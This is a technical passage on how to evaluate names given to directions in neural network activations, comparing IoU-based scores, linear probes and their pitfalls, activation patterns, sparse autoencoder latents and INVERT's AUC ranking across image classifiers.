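Network Dissection counts the different names above a cut-off of 0.04. The 2023 study avoids choosing a cut-off by averaging over all of them. Let φᵢ be the validation IoU of detector i for its assigned name. For every cut-off ξ between 0 and 1, S1 counts the detectors that reach it and S2 counts the different names among those detectors. Each score is the area under the resulting curve:

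$$S^1 = \int_0^1 \#\{i : \varphi_i \ge \xi\}\, d\xi = \sum_i \varphi_i$$

$$S^2 = \int_0^1 \#\{\text{names with some } \varphi_i \ge \xi\}\, d\xi = \sum_{\text{names}} \max_{i \text{ with that name}} \varphi_i$$

The integrals reduce to sums because a detector with an IoU of 0.3 counts at every cut-off up to 0.3 and so adds 0.3 to the area. S1 is the sum of all the detectors' IoUs, and S2 is the sum of only the highest IoU for each name. If two detectors named "car" score 0.30 and 0.20 and one named "tree" scores 0.10, S1 is 0.60 and S2 is 0.40.

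In the 2023 study, the learned rotation had a higher S1 than the natural axes in all four image classifiers. S2 rose clearly in ResNet18 but stayed about level in VGG16. These scores appear only in bar charts, but the 2025 study gives figures for the same method on ResNet18. With 512 directions, S1 was 60.93 and S2 was 28.39, compared with 34.61 and 18.74 for the natural axes.

### Duplicate names

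The 2023 study also compared its directions with a supervised basis, in which each direction comes from a classifier trained on the labels for one concept. The supervised basis had 660 directions, one for each object or part, while the learned rotations had 512. Since each supervised direction has its own name, the S1 and S2 of the supervised basis are equal. The unsupervised directions had a higher S1 and a lower S2 than the supervised basis. In VGG16, even the natural axes had a higher S1 than the supervised basis.

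Duplicate names explain much of why directions found without labels appear to match the labels better than directions trained on them. Suppose two detectors each fire on a different half of the car area and on nothing else. Each has an IoU of 0.5. Together they add 1.0 to S1, as much as one perfect car detector, but only 0.5 to S2. An unsupervised method can also place many directions on concepts that are easy to outline, whereas the supervised basis must have one direction for every concept, including those it detects badly.

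Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that the duplicates may be a strength. A network may represent one concept along several directions, and a supervised basis with one direction per concept would miss all but one. They also acknowledge that each duplicate leaves one fewer direction for other concepts. S1 cannot show whether the duplicates are useful, because it rises with every small overlap. In the 2025 study's tests on EfficientNet, another image classifier, 1,280 directions from principal component analysis (PCA) had the highest S1 of any method, 48.0, but an average IoU of only about 0.04. Their S2 was 3.1, compared with 19.0 for one version of the new method.

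### Dropping the right angles

*Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024), which came between the two studies, added a classification loss to the search so that the directions would also reflect how the network uses its activations. The 2025 study develops this idea by giving each detector its own threshold and margin, penalizing detectors that fire on too many or too few patches (for ResNet18, more than 50,000 or fewer than 400), and putting extra weight on patches that activate many detectors.

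Its main new loss uses the layers above the one under study. The method shifts each patch's activation to a point on the decision boundary of every detector, and the loss rewards directions that make the network's prediction as uncertain as possible after the shift. If the detectors capture what the network relies on, its prediction should become uncertain at that point. In the unconstrained variant, the shift may go in any direction. In the constrained variant, it must be a combination of the method's estimates of the directions along which the network writes the concepts.

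The 2025 study first tested the constrained variant on artificial data with three known concepts. Each patch was a vector of eight numbers and contained exactly one concept. Every concept had a strength in every patch, drawn from between 2.75 and 5 if the patch contained it and between 0 and 2.25 if not. Two further directions carried random variation unrelated to the concepts. An artificial image consisted of two patches, and a small network learned to tell which pair of concepts it contained. The method received the activations but not the concept labels, and these are the IoUs of the three detectors it learned:

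| | Concept 0 | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Detector 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Naming is trivial here because each detector matches one concept perfectly and the others not at all. The test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but none of them hold for real images. In the test, the concepts never shared a patch, they were equally common, there was a gap between weak and strong values, and the researchers asked for the right number of detectors.

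IoU can be perfect even for a direction that measures a concept's strength badly, because it depends only on which side of the threshold each patch falls on. In the same data, when the researchers removed a loss that keeps each detector from responding to the other concepts, the detectors still found the same three groups of patches, but the error in their estimates of concept strength rose from 0.06 to 0.31.

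### The names in ResNet18

The most detailed results on real images come from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained to classify scenes. All methods in this table used 512 directions:

| | Natural axes | PCA | Constrained variant | Unconstrained variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors with IoU above 0.04 | 414 | 180 | 407 | 407 |
| Different names among them | 204 | 63 | 269 | 264 |
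| Mean precision | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Mean recall | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Mean F1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Mean average precision | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Mean IoU | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| S1 | 34.61 | 19.41 | 50.29 | 52.51 |
| S2 | 18.74 | 5.62 | 36.99 | 37.78 |

Precision, recall and F1 are computed over patches, while IoU, S1 and S2 are computed over the pixels of the enlarged maps. This is why the mean F1 and the mean IoU don't satisfy the conversion formula given earlier.

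The learned directions passed the cut-off no more often than single units, but their names repeated less often. They averaged about 1.5 detectors per name, compared with 2.0 for the units and 2.9 for PCA. Most of PCA's named detectors were for textures, with 125 of the 180 sharing 32 texture names.

Average precision summarizes precision as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, so it depends on how a direction ranks the patches rather than on any one threshold. By this measure, the constrained variant beats the natural axes by only 0.04, and on F1 it is 0.01 behind. PCA is far behind on both, so badly placed thresholds cannot fully explain its poor results. The constrained variant's typical detector is therefore only a modest improvement over a single unit, but its whole set of detectors covers a much wider variety of concepts.

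That gain did not appear in every network. In VGG16, the constrained variant's 367 named detectors had 85 different names, compared with 90 for the natural axes. 260 of these detectors were named after parts of objects and shared 14 names. PCA had the most named detectors in VGG16 (470) but the fewest different names (38).

The ranking of the methods also depends on which total is used. On ResNet18, the 2023 rotation has a higher S1 than the constrained variant (60.93 against 50.29) but a lower S2 (28.39 against 36.99). S2 is the better measure for anyone who wants a set of names that covers as much of the layer as possible.

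### What a name means when recall is low

If a detector for the concept "car" had the constrained variant's average precision and recall, and 600 patches contained a car, it would fire on 120 of them and on about 28 patches without a car. A patch on which it fires very probably contains a car, but one learns almost nothing when it doesn't fire, because it misses four in five of the patches with cars. "Car" is a reasonable name for what the firings have in common, but "the network's car detector" would be a poor description.

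Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that the training objective is one cause of the low recall. It pushes each patch to set off as few detectors as possible, even though a patch in Broden can have several labels. On average, a patch set off 1.28 detectors, compared with 3.08 in a supervised basis that the 2025 study trained on the same names.

The labels probably contribute too. Of the constrained variant's 407 named detectors, 236 are named after scenes, and Broden applies a scene label to the whole image. A detector that fires only on the bed in every bedroom would have low recall for "bedroom", because the walls and floor also count as bedroom.

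Two experiments in the 2025 study tested how much recall could be recovered without changing the directions. The first merged all detectors with the same name into one that fires whenever any of them does. The second kept the detectors separate but used the labels to tune their thresholds for F1.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained variant as learned | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
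| Detectors with the same name merged | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Thresholds refitted with labels | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Supervised basis | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Merging detectors with the same name raised recall from 0.20 to 0.35, so they cover partly different patches. The researchers' pictures of the firings also show that the patches that set off one duplicate mostly differ from those that set off another. "Car" may therefore name several directions for different kinds or views of cars, which the list has no separate words for.

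Yet the merged detectors outlined concepts less accurately overall, with a summed IoU of 30.77, compared with 36.99 for the best single detector for each name. For some names, the extra detectors must have recovered too little of the concept to make up for the stray area they added. So some duplicates detect useful parts of a concept, while others have its name only because no other name on the list fits them better.

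Refitting the thresholds more than doubled recall but reduced precision by a quarter. Precision fell because the directions rank many of the missed patches among patches without the concept, so a threshold low enough to include the missed patches also admits false positives. Refitting the threshold is also a useful test of an individual direction's name. If recall rises and precision stays about the same, the name probably fits and the original threshold was too strict. If precision drops sharply, the direction probably responds to something narrower than the name, or to something else that overlaps with it.

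Duplicate names also complicate explanations that use them. When the 2025 study broke down ResNet18's prediction of "baseball field" for one photo into contributions from concepts, two different directions were both named "grass", so a reader who sees only the names cannot tell how they differ.

### A check without a concept list

All the scores so far depend on Broden's labels. To evaluate detectors without those labels, the 2025 study also used CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. CLIP turns each image into a vector, and images with similar content usually get nearby vectors. For each detector, the researchers took the 100 images where its confidence was highest, cropped each to the area where it fired, and computed the average distance between the CLIP vectors of the crops. A small distance means that CLIP represents the crops similarly, whether or not the concept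 list has a word for what they show.

On ResNet18, the mean distance was 6.73 for the constrained variant, 7.02 for the natural axes and 7.50 for PCA, the same order as by precision. On VGG16, the constrained variant and the natural axes had similar precisions, 0.62 and 0.58, but their CLIP distances were 7.09 and 7.50. The learned directions may pick out consistent groups of patches that the Broden labels don't capture.

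The CLIP score uses only the images on which a detector is most confident, where even a poor detector tends to look consistent. It favors narrow detectors, since crops of one kind of car resemble each other more than crops of all cars do, so a high score does not make up for low recall. It also cannot confirm that a detector's name is correct, because a detector called "horse" that fires only on cows would score very well.

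### When the right name is missing

Doumanoglou and colleagues warn that gaps in the annotations may bias the naming test against directions learned without labels. They call the test a best-effort evaluation and show EfficientNet detectors with an IoU below 0.04 that still each seem to respond to one recognizable thing. About a fifth of the constrained directions in EfficientNet (267 of 1,280) passed the cut-off, compared with four fifths in ResNet18. Part of this difference may come from how well the labels match what each network learned. ResNet18 had learned to classify scenes, and Broden has many scene labels, whereas EfficientNet had learned the more varied classes of ImageNet.

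The bias is clearest in the comparison with the supervised basis, whose directions are learned from the same labels used to score them. A direction for something Broden doesn't label will score lower, even if it detects that thing well. The comparison with units and PCA is fairer because those directions don't come from the labels either, though the missing labels may not affect every method equally. The bias also doesn't mean that the low-scoring detectors are good. The only evidence for them is that their pictures look consistent.

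An intervention can provide better evidence when the concept list has no suitable entry. In a small experiment, researchers trained a network to recognize three chess pieces and stamped the word "rook" on half of the training images of rooks. The network learned to rely on the stamp. When the researchers stamped every test image, the network classified all of them as rooks, and its accuracy fell from 93 to 34 percent. The method learned six directions from the training images without any information about the stamp. The researchers looked at where the detectors fired and found one that responded to the stamp, with an IoU of 0.85 against the known stamp positions. Reducing the stamp's contribution wherever this detector fired raised accuracy on the stamped images to 65 percent and lowered accuracy on clean images by one point. In nine out of ten trials, the same change along a random direction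 made no difference.

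## A separate detector fitted for each concept

The scores so far test an unnamed direction against labelled samples. A researcher can also use the labels to train a linear probe for every concept on the list, and then give the unnamed direction the name of the probe it most resembles. The usual measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If v_c is the weight vector of the probe for concept c, the name is

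$$\hat{c} = \underset{c \in C}{\arg\max}\; \frac{w \cdot v_c}{\lVert v_c \rVert}$$

This comparison needs no threshold for w and, once the probes are fitted, no samples. But the name can only be as good as the probes, and a probe can detect its concept well while pointing in a misleading direction.

### How a probe gets its direction

A linear probe computes v·x + b and gives the answer "yes" when the result is positive. Logistic regression turns the result into a probability p with the sigmoid function. It then chooses v and b to make −log p small on the positives and −log(1 − p) small on the negatives. A linear support vector machine (SVM) looks for the widest gap between the two groups. With labels t of +1 and −1, it minimizes

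$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; 1 - t_i(v \cdot x_i + b)\big) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$$

A sample adds nothing to the sum once it lies far enough on its correct side, so the samples near the boundary determine the direction. The last term penalizes large weights, and smaller weights mean a wider gap. Such a penalty is called regularization, and logistic regression often includes one too.

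Been Kim and colleagues introduced the term "concept activation vector" (CAV) in 2018 for the weight vector of such a probe, which points from samples without the concept towards samples with it. They wanted to test whether a classifier's prediction depends on a concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the test as measuring the share of samples for which a small step along the CAV would raise the score of a given class. A share near one half suggests that the concept has little influence. A CAV has a name from the start, so it can serve as a reference for unnamed directions.

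In the same year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, used probes to describe directions inside a classifier. The last layer of an image classifier has one weight vector for each class, and the projection of the activations onto it gives the class its score. Their method rewrites the vector w_k of class k as a sum of concept vectors with positive coefficients, plus a remainder r:

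$$w_k = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + \dots + s_n q_n + r$$

The concept vectors come from logistic probes, one for each of 660 objects and parts in Broden. The researchers trained the probes on single grid positions with 20 negatives for every positive. They picked the negatives in five rounds, favoring informative ones, and rescaled each vector to length 1. The method adds concepts one at a time, choosing the one that leaves the smallest remainder of the direction being named. For vectors of length 1, the first choice is the concept with the highest cosine similarity to that direction, so naming a direction after its nearest probe is the same as stopping after one step.

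The later steps show how much a single name leaves out. "Hedge" is a reasonable one-word name for the topiary garden direction, but it contributed only 21 percent of the score for one photo that a network classified as a topiary garden. Six more concepts, including "palm", "tail" and "sheep", brought the total to 54 percent, and the remainder accounted for the other 46. For a living room, "wall" contributed 25 percent and the remainder 40.

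### More dimensions than samples

A probe in a D-dimensional layer has D weights and a threshold. Fitting it to output +1 for every positive sample and −1 for every negative one means solving n equations in D + 1 unknowns, where n is the number of samples. If n is at most D + 1, the equations have a solution for any labels, barring special cases such as two identical samples with different labels. A probe fitted to 100 images in a 512-dimensional layer can therefore separate two groups chosen by coin flips as well as it can separate images with cars from images without them.

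Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found this with real concepts in *Probing the Probes*. They trained logistic probes without regularization for 148 kinds of object in the Broden dataset, using activations from a late layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. Each probe had 50 positive and 50 negative images, with many thousands of activations per image. All 148 probes classified their training images perfectly, so training accuracy cannot rank these concepts. On new images, the average accuracy was 81 percent.

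When one direction separates the training samples perfectly, infinitely many others do too. Without regularization, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so there is no single best solution, and the direction found depends on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards the SVM's widest-gap direction, while Adam, another common optimizer, gives a clearly different distribution of weights. Changing the optimizer could therefore change the name a direction receives. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, uses two- and three-dimensional data to show that a probe's weight vector can turn through a considerable angle while its loss stays low.

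Regularization narrows the choice of direction, and held-out samples can reveal that a probe has memorized its training data. In language, a held-out split can miss memorization because the same words appear in both parts. To address this, Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task in 2019, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on such labels only by memorizing words. A probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. In ELMo, a language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate for parts of speech than probes on the second, but probes on the second layer were considerably more selective.

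All of these checks guard against fitting noise, but they don't show whether a detector has learned a concept or its usual surroundings. A car detector that responds to roads can still do well on held-out photos, because the cars in them usually appear with roads too. Comparing it with detectors fitted to random labels doesn't reveal the problem either, because random labels are unrelated to both cars and roads.

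### Probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much the surroundings contribute by training probes without any examples of the concept. For horses, for example, they first trained an ordinary probe and ran it on further images without horses until it had wrongly detected a horse in 50 of them. They then trained a second probe with those 50 images as its positive examples. Across 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74 percent accuracy at detecting the actual concept, compared with 81 percent for ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing.

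The two probes for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which are found in the same room, had a cosine similarity of 0.44. A direction that responds to pasture and fences could therefore resemble the "horse" probe more than many correctly named directions do.

The 0.62 probably overstates the problem, because the method makes the probes similar. The second probe is trained on images that the first scored highly, and it uses the same training negatives. Some of the apparent mistakes may also have been unlabelled horses. The 74 percent is harder to dismiss, and pictures of what activates the probes are consistent with it. The "car" probe responded to roads and vegetation, and the "building" probe often responded to the upper corners of the image, where outdoor photos tend to show sky.

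The study proposes other measures to report beside accuracy. "Hard accuracy" is the accuracy on test images whose background the researchers have replaced with a random image that lacks the concept. The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that falls inside the outline of the object. These are averages over five repeats:

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
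|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Logistic regression, one weight per channel | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Trained on object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Trained on object outlines, one weight per channel | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

With new backgrounds, the ordinary probe is barely better than chance. Part of the drop may be because pasted images look unnatural, but the probes trained on outlines lose much less accuracy. These probes have the lowest accuracy on normal images and the highest on altered ones, so choosing probes by ordinary accuracy would favor those that depend more on background. Using one weight per channel for the whole image, instead of one at every position, raised hard accuracy for every type of probe in the table and leaves far fewer weights to fit.

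A third measure, robustness, compares each image's activations before and after a change such as flipping it or removing its color. It is 1 minus the average absolute cosine between the probe and the resulting change in activations. The ordinary probe scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but a random direction in a 10,000-dimensional space would average about 0.992, because it is nearly perpendicular to any given change. A high score is therefore little evidence that a probe is good, although a low score can identify a bad one.

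Hard accuracy and the segmentation score are the useful measures for naming. A researcher could drop any concept whose probe fails them, then compare the remaining probes with w.

### Reading a concept and writing it

Even a probe that ignores the background need not point along the direction in which the network writes the concept. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, show this with two numbers. The concept has strength y and adds to the activations along (1, 0). An unrelated quantity ε, the distractor, adds along (1, 1):

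$$x = y\,(1, 0) + \varepsilon\,(1, 1) = (y + \varepsilon,\; \varepsilon)$$

Subtracting the second number from the first recovers y exactly, so the perfect detector is w = (1, −1). It puts as much weight on the second number as on the first, though the second contains nothing about the concept. The angle between the detector and the writing direction (1, 0) is 45 degrees, so their cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

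The distractor largely determines where the detector points. If ε were added along (1, −1) instead, the network would still write the concept along (1, 0), but the perfect detector would be (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the earlier detector (1, −1). Two perfect probes for the same concept, trained on datasets with different distractors, can therefore have a cosine of 0, and a direction correctly named "car" may have a cosine near 0 with the "car" probe. Scoring the direction on labelled samples avoids this problem because it tests the direction's output on those samples instead of comparing its weights with the probe's.

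Kindermans and colleagues also tested whether distractors matter in a real network, VGG16. For its neurons, directions estimated from the data captured more of the information in the input than the neurons' weight vectors did, which suggests that distractors matter there.

The problem was already familiar in brain research, where people train classifiers on recordings from many sensors and may read the weights as a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who trusted such a map might cut in the wrong place. In one of their examples, two experimental conditions differ only in the first of two channels, but the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2) because the second channel helps cancel noise in the first. The correlation with the condition is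 0.83 for the first channel alone, 0.04 for the second alone, and 0.92 for both together.

Their remedy converts a detector w into an estimate a of the writing direction, which they call a pattern:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x)}$$

Here Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the activations. The product Σ_x w lists how strongly each activation varies together with the detector's output. In the two-number example, let y and ε be independent with variance 1. Then

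$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x) = 1$$

and the formula returns (1, 0), the true writing direction. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* puts the formula to its original use, finding which areas of the cortex a speech decoder relied on.

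The result depends on the distractor being independent of the concept. If the two have a covariance of 0.5, the detector (1, −1) still recovers y perfectly, but the pattern becomes (1.5, 0.5), which leans towards the distractor. Patterns therefore also reflect whatever usually accompanies the concept.

Pahde and colleagues applied patterns to concept activation vectors. With yes-or-no labels, a pattern computed from the labels reduces to the mean activation of the positives minus that of the negatives. To find the true direction, they added concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photos of skin lesions, and measured how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the pattern had a higher cosine with the true direction than the SVM probe did. The probe had the higher AUC, as one would expect. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend patterns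 for measuring or removing a concept's influence, and suggest ordinary probes for deciding whether a sample contains the concept.

The choice matters more in some networks than in others. The researchers trained classifiers that wrongly relied on the timestamp, then retrained them to ignore the estimated direction. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the evidence for a prediction was 62 percent without this correction, 55 percent after correction with the SVM direction and 26 percent after correction with the pattern. In ResNet18, the shares were 30, 29 and 28 percent.

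The difference of means in the table above is a pattern, and it had the lowest hard accuracy. The two studies are compatible because their concepts relate differently to the rest of the image. A timestamp that researchers paste onto photos of one disease has little to do with the rest of the picture. Horses, however, are often photographed in pasture, so the average image of a horse includes grass.

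The evidence that probes miss the writing direction is weaker in language models. In a post for SaferAI, Fabien trained probes for gender on the language model GPT-J. He then took pairs such as "her favorite color is" and "his favorite color is" and swapped only the part of the activations that lay along the probe's direction. If that direction carried gender, the model's next-word predictions should have swapped too, but they mostly did not. A direction optimized for the swap worked well. Fabien later became less enthusiastic about this optimized direction. It did much worse on ordinary web text in which a program had swapped the pronouns and names, while removing the difference of means still worked reasonably well. Ordinary probes did better in the older GPT-2 than in GPT-J.

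Before comparing an unnamed direction with a set of references, one therefore has to know whether it is a detector or a pattern. A detector should be compared with probe weights, ideally from probes trained on the same data. A sparse autoencoder has both kinds of direction. Its encoder uses detectors to compute the latents from the activations, and its decoder uses the latents to reconstruct the activations, so the decoder's directions should be compared with patterns. In the two-number example, comparing a detector with a pattern would give the right concept a cosine of only 0.71, and another concept could easily score higher.

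### From a concept to a few latents

Probes can also run the search by concept, to find which latents of a sparse autoencoder carry it. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, does this for SDXL-Turbo, a network that generates images from text, using an autoencoder with 5,120 latents. For each of 20 kinds of object, the method generates images and has a segmentation model outline the object. It then proceeds as follows:

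1. Average each latent over the patches inside the outlines and express it as a share of the total activation. Subtract the latent's share on other objects, and rank the latents by the difference.
2. Train a regularized logistic probe on all latents to separate patches inside the outline from patches outside it, and measure its accuracy on held-out images.
3. Train probes on only the k highest-ranked latents, and find the smallest k whose held-out accuracy is at least 95 percent of the full probe's. If the full probe reaches 90 percent, the target is 85.5.

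The third step is limited to 64 latents and uses a binary search, so it needs only a few probes. Patches from the same image never appear in both the training and held-out data. Comparing patches within one image also reduces the problem with backgrounds, because the inside and outside patches share a scene and style.

The 95 percent rule can be too lenient when a concept is rare, because it is based on accuracy. If an object fills a tenth of the patches and the full probe is right on 94 percent of all patches, the target is 89.3 percent. A probe that never fires would be right on 90 percent, so a single useless latent could pass. Using balanced accuracy would avoid this problem.

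Baker's main test of the chosen latents is to change them and check whether the picture changes. Turning them down removed the object from 68 percent of images when the method set the strength automatically, and from 83 percent when the strength was chosen by a search over generated images. Other objects survived in about 99 percent of cases. SAeUron, an earlier method that chooses its latents by generating many test images, removed the object in 72 percent of cases and preserved other objects in 94 percent, but selecting the latents took roughly 9,000 times as much computation.

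The averages hide large differences between concepts. Bears and waterfalls disappeared almost every time, but people hardly ever did at either strength. Yet adding the "human" latents to other pictures changed an image classifier's score for "human" about three times as much as its scores for other objects. The latents evidently add something human to a picture, but the network can produce people without them. Baker points out that later layers and the text prompt can restore what an edit at one layer removes.

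Because ESSI searches by concept, a latent that it selects for "horse" may still fit another name, such as "dog" or "bear", better.

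## Ranking concepts by AUC

A researcher can also skip the probes and rank concepts by how well projections onto the direction separate inputs that contain each concept from inputs that don't. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) do this with AUC in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. Their method, INVERT, needs no threshold or outlines, only labels for which images contain a concept. They apply it to neurons but define it for any combination of neurons that yields one number per input, which includes directions. If a unit produces a grid of activations, INVERT reduces the grid to its average or maximum.

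### From pairs of images to a p-value

INVERT uses the pairwise AUC formula given earlier, except that a tie counts as 0 instead of 0.5. The difference matters for sparse autoencoder latents, which are exactly zero on most samples. A latent that fires on 40 percent of the positives and on no negatives gets 0.40 with INVERT's formula and 0.70 with the earlier one.

The number of pairs in which the positive has the higher projection is a familiar quantity in statistics, the Mann-Whitney U. *ULV* (2024), a paper on comparing groups of cells, explains that it carries the same information as a sum of ranks. Sort all samples by projection, number them from the lowest, and write R₊ for the sum of the positives' ranks. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives,

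$$U = R_+ - \frac{n_+(n_+ + 1)}{2}, \qquad AUC = \frac{U}{n_+ n_-}$$

In the earlier example, the positives 2.6 and 1.9 have ranks 5 and 3 among the five samples. U is therefore 8 − 3 = 5, and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83, as before, but computing it this way takes one sort instead of comparing every pair.

The link to Mann-Whitney also provides a significance test. Its null hypothesis is that positives and negatives have the same distribution of projections. If that is true and there are no ties, the AUC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

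$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}$$

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. For one class, σ is 0.041, so an AUC above 0.58 has a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Bykov and colleagues wanted such a test because the IoU scores in Network Dissection are often so low that the match with a name might be a coincidence.

### Searching over combinations

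INVERT can also name a unit with a formula. It uses the same kind of beam search as Mu and Andreas, but ranks the formulas by AUC. For ImageNet, the concepts are the 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories, such as "truck", from the lexical database WordNet. If the search keeps the three best formulas at each length, every round tests 17,676 new ones, because it joins each of the three to every concept and every negation, once with AND and once with OR.

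A formula gives one yes or no per image, so joining two concepts takes much less computation than combining their outlines. The researcher can also require a formula to cover at least a share α of the images, and the choice of α has a large effect on the names.

### Neurons whose meaning is known

The output neurons of a classifier have known meanings, because training assigned each of them a class. Bykov and colleagues used both methods to name the output neurons of five networks and counted the correct names:

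| Network | Task | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | classify images | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogleNet | classify images | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet161 | classify images | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | outline objects | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| FCN | outline objects | 95.2% | 95.2% |

The large gaps come mostly from the kind of data each method received. An output neuron of a classifier gives one number for a whole image, so Network Dissection can only mark the whole image or none of it. The test used 20,000 images, about 20 per class. If each neuron fired on its top 0.5 percent of images, as is usual for Network Dissection, it fired on 100 whole images, of which at most about 20 showed its class. The researchers made the outlines from bounding boxes, so a similar class whose objects fill more of the picture could score higher than the right one. INVERT received the same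 kind of labels the classifiers learned from.

The last two networks favored Network Dissection, because these networks score every pixel and the dataset had proper outlines. INVERT had only labels for whole images and used the highest value in each map, yet it did as well or slightly better. This result is more impressive than its large lead on the classifiers.

Even with the favorable data, INVERT misnamed more than a quarter of ResNet18's output neurons. Similar classes probably all have AUCs close to 1 on an output neuron, and with 20 positive images per class, a few images can change which class ranks first. Hidden units are likely to be harder to name, because their concept may not be on the list.

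The scores carry over to new photos. For each of 46 classes in another collection, Caltech101, Bykov and colleagues found the hidden neuron with the highest AUC on the matching ImageNet concept. They then used these neurons as a classifier without any training on the new data. Across four networks, the classifier was right for 40 to 63 percent of the images, compared with 2 percent for guessing and 92 to 98 percent for a trained linear layer. Because the test used only the best neuron for each concept, it shows that the best detectors work on new images but doesn't show whether a typical neuron's name is right.

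### Narrow names and the minimum share

Without a minimum share, one narrow class usually has the highest AUC on ImageNet. ImageNet's classes don't overlap and are equally large, so the AUC of "A OR B" is close to the average of the AUCs of A and B. The best single class therefore scores higher than nearly any combination, even if the unit responds to a whole family of classes. With IoU, by contrast, adding a weakly related concept often raises the score.

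Bykov and colleagues call the result a trade-off between simplicity and precision. Raising α forces the search towards broader names, which have a lower AUC. For Neuron 88 of ResNet18, they show three formulas of length three:

| Formula | Share of images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck, AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
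| public transport OR motor vehicle, AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

The data don't determine the right α. The first formula has the best score, but "large vehicles" might describe the unit better, and a researcher who reports only the first would miss that the unit also tends to respond to other trucks. When Oikarinen and colleagues compared scores, this form of AUC fell in only 53 percent of cases where a concept lost some of its positive labels, so it is poor at detecting names that are too narrow.

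Like balanced accuracy, AUC can be high for a rare concept despite many false positives. The first formula has about 150 positives among the 50,000 images. At an AUC of 0.96, about 2,000 negatives on average have a higher activation than a random positive.

Requiring a concept to be true of a minimum share of images becomes essential when concepts overlap. On photos from ADE20k, where one image can have many labels, single concepts reached a mean AUC of 0.90 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes. Formulas of two concepts reached 0.997, and AUC rose similarly in the other three layers tested. This is probably because AND can pick out a tiny set of images. If a formula is true of only one image, its AUC is the share of other images that rank below that one. Joining two unrelated concepts with AND would therefore give an AUC of 1 if they appear together only in the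 unit's top image.

### "Car" or "ocean"

Unit 205 in an earlier layer of the same ResNet18 got the name "car" from IoU and "ocean" from AUC. The IoU for "ocean" was 0, yet ocean scenes were among the images that activated the unit most.

IoU is computed over all pixels in the dataset, so a scene with few images covers too few pixels to overlap much with a unit that fires on 0.5 percent of the total. AUC, as used here, instead ranks images by the unit's average activation. A moderate response to a whole seascape can therefore raise an image's rank more than a strong response to one small car.

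Bykov and colleagues consider "ocean" the better name, based on the images that activate the unit most. But they ranked those images by average activation, and AUC also depends on the unit's activations, so some agreement between the two is expected. The evidence for "car" is also weak. Each unit's best IoU in this layer averaged 0.012 (standard deviation 0.001), so "car" almost certainly fell below Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. The unit may well respond to a texture or shape that neither word describes.

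Across that layer, the names chosen by IoU had a mean AUC of 0.55, barely above chance, while those chosen by AUC had 0.88. In the last convolutional layer, the means were 0.84 and 0.90. The choice of score therefore matters most in layers where no concept on the list fits well.

### What a small p-value shows

Every INVERT name that Bykov and colleagues show has a p-value below 0.05. For one unit of a vision transformer, a poor name had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's names all had p-values below 0.005. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because INVERT chose its names for their high AUC on the same images. Among 1,000 unrelated classes, about five would fall below 0.005 by chance, and at least one would 99 percent of the time. A correction for the number of tests, such as the Bonferroni correction in *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), accounts for these chance results.

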